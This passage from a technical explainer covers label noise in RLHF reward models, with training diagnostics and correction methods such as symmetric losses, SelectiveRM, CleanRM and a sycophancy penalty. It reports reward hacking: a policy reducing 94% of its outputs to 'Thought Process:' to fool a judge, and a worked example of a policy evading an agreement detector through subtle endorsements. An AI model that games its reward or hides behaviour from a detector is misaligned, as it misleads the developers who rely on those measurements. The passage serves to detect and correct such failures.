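Gupta and Joshi find a similar split across the literature. They call a false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce that behaviour. Exploitable errors made training stall or collapse, sometimes when the initial error rate was low. Systematic errors that the policy couldn't trigger lowered accuracy gradually or had a limited effect. In one study, a language model acting as judge tended to approve answers that opened like reasoning, and 94% of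 the policy's outputs became just the words "Thought Process:".

This evidence comes from a narrow set of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical. The survey also mostly excludes reward models trained on human preferences. These reward models may be easier to exploit than a set of unit tests, because a bias towards polish or agreement applies to many prompts.

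### What to log during training

Three measurements would have revealed the stall in the arithmetic experiment: true performance on a checked sample, the false-positive rate over time, and the share of outputs just past the true boundary. The earlier yes/no reward, which accepts anything above −0.51 although the true boundary is 0, shows how these measurements change together.

| Optimisation strength β | Outputs rewarded | Truly good outputs | False-positive rate | Outputs between the boundaries |
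|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 16% | 18% | 15% |
| 1 | 55% | 28% | 38% | 27% |
| 2 | 77% | 39% | 62% | 38% |
| 3 | 90% | 46% | 82% | 44% |
| 5 | 99% | 50% | 97% | 48% |

The reward climbs to 99% and the share of rewarded outputs that are bad stays at 49% throughout, so neither shows that anything is wrong. Zhang tracked this kind of share, so the flat trend Zhang found doesn't by itself rule out a rising false-positive rate. Performance on new problems is stronger evidence that the leaky tests did little harm.

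To measure true performance, experts should judge a random sample of the policy's outputs by the designer's standard, without seeing their rewards. If 70% of 200 sampled outputs are good, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. The policy shouldn't have trained on the prompts, and using the same prompts at every check makes the results easier to compare. In one run by Plesner and colleagues, a language model with 4 billion parameters judged whether programs would pass their tests. The rewards it gave kept rising while the policy's true score on new problems fell from 0.704 to 0.652. Only the true score showed that the policy was getting worse, though they warn that the rewards and true scores came from different problems and that they ran this judge only once.

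**False-positive rate over time.** The same sample gives the share of bad outputs that the reward model scores as good. This estimate is less precise because it uses only the bad outputs; with 60 of them and a rate of 80%, the margin is about 10 points. Checks should be frequent early in training, since the rate in the arithmetic experiment was close to 100% after a tenth of the steps. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting error rates on the policy's own outputs at both the start and the end of training, because a fixed test set can't show how they change.

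**Outputs just past the boundary.** In arithmetic, the developer can track the share of answers that are wrong but within the limit. With a reward model, the developer first has to use an expert audit to estimate how far the learned boundary has moved. If judges call 20% of bad responses good at every level of quality, outputs between the true and learned boundaries have learned rewards between 0 and 0.41. The developer can count these outputs automatically at every step and send extra samples of them to the experts.

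This share can rise even when training is going well, because poor outputs pass through the range as they improve. With the graded reward from the same judges, the share rises from 15% at the start to 18% at β = 1, then falls to 11% at β = 2 and 3% at β = 3. With the yes/no reward, it keeps rising towards 49%. If the share stays high after true performance stops improving, the policy is probably stuck between the two boundaries.

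A reward model trained only on comparisons has no acceptance boundary, so the developer needs a different count. One option is to pair each sampled output with the starting model's response to the same prompt and ask experts which is better. The developer can then track how often the reward model prefers the worse response, counting pairs where the worse response is more polished separately from pairs where it is less polished.

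## Correcting the labels, the fit or the reward

In the refund example, judges labelled 500 of 1,000 replies "good", although only 375 were, because they let through one in five of the bad ones. A developer who has only the labels can't know this. If 625 replies were good and strict judges rejected one in five of them, they would also label 500 replies "good". The reward model should score the mislabelled replies as bad in the first case and as good in the second, but the labels look the same in both, and even a million more wouldn't show the developer which case applies.

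*Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) uses this construction to prove a general limit. Let ρ be an upper bound on the sum of the two flip rates at any response. Then for every method that learns only from recorded labels, there is a case where its average error rate is at least ρ/16 higher than that of the best possible classifier. The refund numbers correspond to ρ = 0.4, which gives a limit of 2.5 percentage points.

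The limit holds even if some responses are certainly good and others certainly bad. A developer can measure how often judges accept the certainly bad responses, but can use that rate for responses near the boundary only if judges err equally often on all bad responses. Judges who never accept a certainly bad response may still accept one in five of those that just miss the standard.

Im and Grigas also show that a classifier chosen to minimise disagreements with the recorded labels has an excess error of at most 3ρ, plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. They conclude that, without further assumptions, ordinary training is already optimal up to constant factors and needs no elaborate correction. At ρ = 0.1, the two limits are 0.6 and 30 percentage points, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. But to be sure of improving, a developer has to add information, usually from experts,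 or assume something about how the judges err.

### Relabelling the close comparisons

The most direct remedy is to have experts relabel the close comparisons. In the pairwise example, polish had a weight of 0.905 because the judges favoured it. That weight falls to about 0.43 if experts who don't favour polish relabel a random half of the close pairs, and to zero if they relabel all of them.

The pairs sent to experts for checking have to be chosen at random. One of the judges described earlier chose the polished response in 140 of 200 close comparisons, including 60 where the plain one was better. A developer might try to save money by sending experts only those 140. The experts would correct the 60 errors but would not see the judge's 20 errors in favour of plain responses. Polished responses would then win 80 of the 200 comparisons, although they are better in 100, and the reward model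 would learn to penalise polish.

Relabelling takes a lot of expert time. If a third of the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF are close and an expert spends three minutes on each, one pass takes about 2,700 hours. Relabelling also fails if the experts share the judges' taste.

### Changing the question or the pairs

Letting judges declare a tie takes much less work. It helps if they pick the more polished response because they see no difference in quality. Suppose judges can tell which response is better in 40% of close pairs and pick the polished one in the rest. If the polished response is better in half of the pairs they can tell apart, polished responses win 80% of all the comparisons. With a tie option that counts as half a win for each side, as in Christiano's experiments, the share falls to 50%. But a tie option doesn't reduce the bias of judges who sincerely think the polished response is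 better, because they won't use it.

Graded answers let judges record a close call as a slight preference, so it doesn't have to count as a decisive win in training. But they don't remove systematic bias, because judges who favour polish can still record ties as slight preferences for the polished response.

A third option is to match the two responses in each close pair on polish, much as the Seed1.5-VL team balanced responses for length. A preference for polish can't decide a comparison between equally polished responses. The clear pairs should still differ in polish, because they keep the fitted weight on polish low. In the pairwise example, matching only the close pairs makes that weight exactly zero.

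If the developer matches every pair on polish, the labels carry no information about it. The weight the reward model gives polish then depends on the network and how it was trained, and may not be zero. Wu's reward model gave higher scores to longer answers even when its labels contained no information about quality.

Matching has two drawbacks. Rewriting a response to change its polish may also change its quality, and the developer can match only on features someone has thought of.

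### Why discarding close pairs doesn't fix the boundary

Discarding the labels where the errors gather leaves the model with no data around the acceptance boundary. Suppose a developer drops every response within one unit of the boundary, which is where the lenient judges made their mistakes. The remaining labels are right on average, but a flexible model could cross one half anywhere between *x* = −1, where 27% of responses are good, and *x* = 1, where 73% are. A logistic curve would cross at 0, but only because the example assumes that true quality follows a logistic curve. If quality is normally distributed around the boundary with a standard deviation of 1, the developer would also be discarding 68% of the responses.

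Discarding close pairs loses information in a similar way. The plain bread answer is slightly better than the polished one because it explains how to test the yeast. A detail like that rarely decides a clear comparison, so a reward model trained only on clear pairs may never learn to reward it. Once a policy is fairly good, most of the improvements it can still make are this small.

The filter may not even remove the bias if the developer estimates the gaps with the biased reward model. As in the audit, a cutoff of 1 then picks out only the close pairs where the plain response is better, and the filter drops them. In the remaining close pairs, the polished response wins 80% of the time, so refitting the model gives polish a weight of 0.905 again.

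### Symmetric losses

Other remedies keep the recorded labels and change how the model learns from them. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the logistic loss with a symmetric one. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(*z*) + ℓ(−*z*) equals a constant *K* for every *z*, where *z* is the recorded winner's reward minus the loser's. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + *e^z*), is symmetric with *K* = 1.

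Now let *z* be the better response's lead, and suppose a share ρ of labels is wrong. The expected loss is

$$(1-\rho)\,\ell(z) + \rho\,\ell(-z) = (1-2\rho)\,\ell(z) + \rho K.$$

If ρ is the same for every pair and below one half, this is the error-free loss multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. The same reward therefore minimises both losses.

Nishimori and colleagues extend the guarantee to judges whose error rate depends on whether the first or the second response is better. They argue that only the average of the two rates matters for a reward model that ignores order, because swapping the responses reverses the label. As an example of one-sided noise, they describe an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers over an older model's regardless of quality.

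The averaging is safe if the order of the responses is random, but it can't remove judges' preference for a recognisable kind of response. In the polish example, judges choose the worse response in 60% of close comparisons where it is more polished. For those pairs the factor 1 − 2ρ is −0.2, so even though the loss is symmetric, training lowers it by ranking the worse response higher.

All the experiments flipped labels at random. In one, a network learned from pairs of images to rank handwritten digits. With 40% of labels flipped, it ranked 58% of test pairs correctly when trained with the logistic loss and 71% with the best symmetric loss. Nishimori and colleagues also trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters directly on comparisons from UltraFeedback, again with 40% of labels flipped. GPT-4o-mini preferred the model's responses to reference responses 60.7% of the time with the sigmoid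 loss and 55.5% with the logistic loss. Another method, which corrected the logistic loss using the true flip rate, scored 55.2%, so a mathematically sound correction with the right rate doesn't always produce a better policy.

The method is easy to apply because it changes only the loss. However, symmetric losses recover the order of the rewards but not their size, and a policy trained with the usual penalty depends on both. Nishimori and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis leaves out errors that vary from item to item, such as more frequent mistakes on similar responses.

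### Leaving out labels that conflict with similar responses

SelectiveRM, which Pan and colleagues propose alongside their estimates of noise in public datasets, allows error rates to vary. It works on single responses and uses optimal transport, which matches two sets of points so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. One set contains the responses with their recorded labels, and the other contains the responses with the reward model's predictions. The mismatch between two points is small if the responses are similar in meaning and the label agrees with the prediction.

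Ordinary optimal transport must match every point, including mislabelled ones. SelectiveRM matches only a chosen share and leaves out the points that are hardest to match, usually those whose labels conflict with predictions for similar responses. The reward model then learns from the matched labels, and SelectiveRM repeats the matching as the model improves. The best share to keep is roughly one minus the labelling error rate, so the developer needs an estimate of that rate.

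Pan and colleagues flipped labels in three datasets and measured how well the learned rewards predicted the correct labels. They used R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. SelectiveRM raised R² from 0.087 to 0.308 on HelpSteer and from 0.642 to 0.772 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The effect on policies was smaller. On HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the safety score of a Qwen model rose from 0.727 to 0.745.

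The method assumes that wrong labels differ from the labels on similar responses. But the replies with a confident tone and an invented deadline might fool seven judges in ten. Among 1,000 such replies, all of them bad, 700 would be labelled "good", and a method that keeps the 70% of labels most consistent with similar responses could discard the 300 correct ones. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that SelectiveRM may perform poorly when noise resembles the systematic patterns of correct labels. Reversing suspect labels in HH-RLHF has the same weakness, as does RIME's denoising rule.

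### Working backwards from the flip rates

If the developer knows both flip rates, it is possible to undo the errors exactly. Solving the earlier formula for the true probability of "good" gives

$$p = \frac{q - f_B}{1 - f_B - f_G},$$

where *q* is the recorded share of "good" labels. For the refund replies, *f*_B is 0.2 and *f*_G is 0, so *p* = (0.5 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.375, which is the correct share.

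Developers can apply the same correction while training a reward model. With these rates, each "good" label counts as usual, while each "bad" label counts as 1.25 "bad" labels minus a quarter of a "good" one. The 500 "bad" labels then count as 625 and subtract 125 from the 500 "good" ones, leaving 375.

If the developer mistakenly thinks that judges label only 10% of bad responses as good, the estimate for the refund replies becomes (0.5 − 0.1)/0.9, or 44%. The model puts its boundary where the recorded share is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The true probability there is (0.55 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.4375, so the boundary is at *x* = log(0.4375/0.5625) = −0.25. The table compares this with other assumptions when the true rates are 20% and 0.

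| Assumed rate, bad called good | Assumed rate, good called bad | Estimated share of good refund replies | Learned boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | −0.51 |
| 10% | 10% | 50% | −0.51 |
| 10% | 0 | 44% | −0.25 |
| 20% | 0 | 37.5% | 0 |
| 30% | 0 | 29% | +0.25 |

Using a single error rate is useless here because it makes the model more confident on both sides of the boundary without moving the boundary (second row). Halving the boundary error reduces the damage to the policy by less than half. With the yes/no reward in the earlier calculation, at least 49% of the policy's outputs were bad however long training continued. Moving the boundary to −0.25 lowers that minimum only to 30%.

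The correction becomes unstable when the rates are high. If both are 45%, each "good" label counts as 5.5 "good" labels minus 4.5 "bad" ones, so a few chance mistakes can dominate the fit. The negative terms are also risky in a network large enough to memorise individual labels. With rates of 20% and 0, such a network can lower the loss without limit by pushing down the score of every response labelled "bad".

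### Estimating the rates from a few expert labels

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a network to predict the two rates for each response, then applies this correction. The method needs a small set of correct labels, which in practice would come from experts. The formula uses the predicted rates to turn each recorded label into an estimate of the correct one. Training adjusts the predicted rates until these estimates match the correct labels on similar responses, again using optimal transport. A second network, the reward model, then learns from the corrected loss.

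The correction is unbiased if the estimated rates are right. The proof that the method estimates them correctly assumes that every response is close to some responses correctly labelled good and others correctly labelled bad. This is most plausible near the acceptance boundary, where good and bad responses look alike, but only if experts have labelled enough responses there.

A random sample may contain too few bad responses near the boundary. Suppose experts label 500 of 10,000 responses. If a tenth of those 500 are near the boundary and half of these are bad, only 25 can be used to measure how often judges let bad responses through. A simple count from 25 responses has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish a rate of 20% from 10%. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 250 bad responses from near the boundary. CleanRM's network may need fewer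 because it pools information from similar responses, but a developer should still use most of the expert labels near the boundary.

Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the training labels clean and corrupted the rest at rates that varied from response to response. The table gives R² on the correct test labels. Of the competing methods with access to clean labels, TrainRef performed best.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
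|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| SelectiveRM, no clean labels | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM with one rate for all errors | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

The weak result with one shared rate supports estimating separate rates, although it doesn't show whether variation between responses or the difference between the two directions mattered more. CleanRM had the highest R² on every dataset, but several other methods had a lower average absolute error.

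Policies trained on the corrected rewards were also safer. A Qwen model's HarmBench score rose from 0.665 without correction to 0.749 with TrainRef and 0.794 with CleanRM. Pan and colleagues trained for only 20 steps, partly to avoid over-optimisation, so the results don't show whether the remaining errors would matter under stronger optimisation.

CleanRM corrects labels on single responses, not on comparisons. The tests that varied the amount of corruption used equal error rates in both directions, and the simulated judges did not favour a surface feature in any of the experiments. A version for comparisons would have to let the error rate depend on which response has the feature, as in the dataset audit.

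### Penalising agreement during optimisation

A developer who can't repair the reward model can adjust its scores while training the policy. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest adjustment that stops training from making a policy more sycophantic. When the user has a false belief, they subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every response that agrees with it. Let *m*₁ be the average of *e*^(β*r*) among the starting model's agreeing responses and *m*₀ the average among its corrections. The penalty is

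$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

The penalty is zero if training without it would reduce agreement. Otherwise, the penalty holds agreement at the starting model's rate. Among policies that agree no more often than the starting model, the resulting policy is the closest in Kullback-Leibler divergence to the one that training would have produced without the penalty.

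The penalty needed generally depends on the optimisation strength, β, but it is 0.905 at any β when every agreeing response scores 0.905 higher than every correction. In the earlier example where a few agreeing responses had very high rewards, no penalty is needed at β = 1, but a penalty of 1.0 is needed at β = 3. A developer who set the penalty after a short trial would leave it at zero.

The penalty also doesn't reduce the starting model's agreement with false beliefs, so a model that endorses half of them will still endorse half after training. Within each group of responses, training still favours other qualities that the reward model overrates, such as polish. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt takes a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also give a version with one penalty for all prompts. That version controls only average agreement, so agreement can rise on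 some prompts if it falls on others.

This correction mainly requires a reliable way to detect agreement and knowledge of which user beliefs are false. Suppose the starting model agrees half the time, and the detector misses one in ten of the agreeing responses because the endorsement is subtle. The developer applies the penalty of 0.905 to the rest. At β = 3, the policy agrees in 71% of its responses, but the detector finds agreement in only 26%, down from 45% at the start. The policy has shifted towards subtle endorsements that escape the penalty, so the developer measures an improvement even though agreement has risen.

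Shapira and colleagues warn about this kind of exploitation but didn't test the penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found that best-of-N selection then produced less sycophantic answers. Nobody has yet shown that the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder penalty.

### Labelling what the policy produces

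Unlike a penalty, which deals with a fault the developer already knows about, REFORM, a method from 2025, searches for unknown faults. It uses the reward model's scores to guide a language model towards responses that the reward model is likely to score wrongly, then adds those responses to the training data. If a reward model overrates polish, the search might produce elaborate answers with almost no content, which an ordinary sample would rarely include. But something other than the faulty reward model has to establish that those answers are bad. If the original judges do this, the search will miss any bias they share with the reward model.

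The policy conducts a similar search during training, so another remedy is to label its outputs at intervals and refit the reward model, which fills in the regions where the original dataset had few labels. The result depends heavily on who provides the new labels. In an earlier example, unusual polish reduced quality by 0.1 times the square of the polish score, and a reward model fitted to ordinary responses missed this effect. Judges who see very polished answers would notice it. But if they still add 0.905 for each unit of polish, they would prefer a level of 0.905/0.2, or about 4.5 standard deviations above average, which lowers quality by about two units. Fresh labels from these judges would stop the policy from increasing polish without limit, but only labels from experts who don't share their taste for polish would bring it back to average.

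Fresh labels also get harder to collect accurately as the policy improves, because its outputs become more alike in quality and more comparisons are close. A better reward may not remove the unwanted feature either, as Egashira and colleagues found when they used a correct checker on some training steps.

### Matching the remedy to the error

None of the tests of these fitting methods used judges who favour a surface feature when quality is nearly equal. Nishimori and colleagues tested symmetric losses only on random flips. The experiments with SelectiveRM and CleanRM come closer, because CleanRM at least was tested on errors that varied between responses. But neither isolated a one-sided bias near the boundary. Papadatos and Freedman's experiment dealt with a real one-sided bias, but nobody measured whether it came from close calls. For this kind of error, the case for expert labels therefore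 rests more on the calculations and Im and Grigas's proof than on experiments.

| Error | Remedy to try first | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips at the same rate everywhere | A symmetric loss, or more labels | A flip rate below one half |
| Occasional labels that conflict with those on similar responses | SelectiveRM | Correct labels being the majority among similar responses |
| Bad responses called good near the acceptance boundary | Flip-rate correction, as in CleanRM | Enough expert labels near the boundary to estimate both rates |
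| Judges choosing by polish when they see no difference in quality | A tie option | Judges knowing when they are guessing |
| Judges sincerely preferring polish in close comparisons | Expert relabelling of a random sample, or close pairs matched on polish | Experts without the same taste, or clear pairs that still differ in polish |
| A learned reward for agreeing with false beliefs | Shapira and colleagues' penalty | A detector that still works when the policy is trained against it |
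| Wrong scores on responses unlike the training data | Expert labels on the policy's own outputs, or a search like REFORM's | Judgements independent of the original bias |
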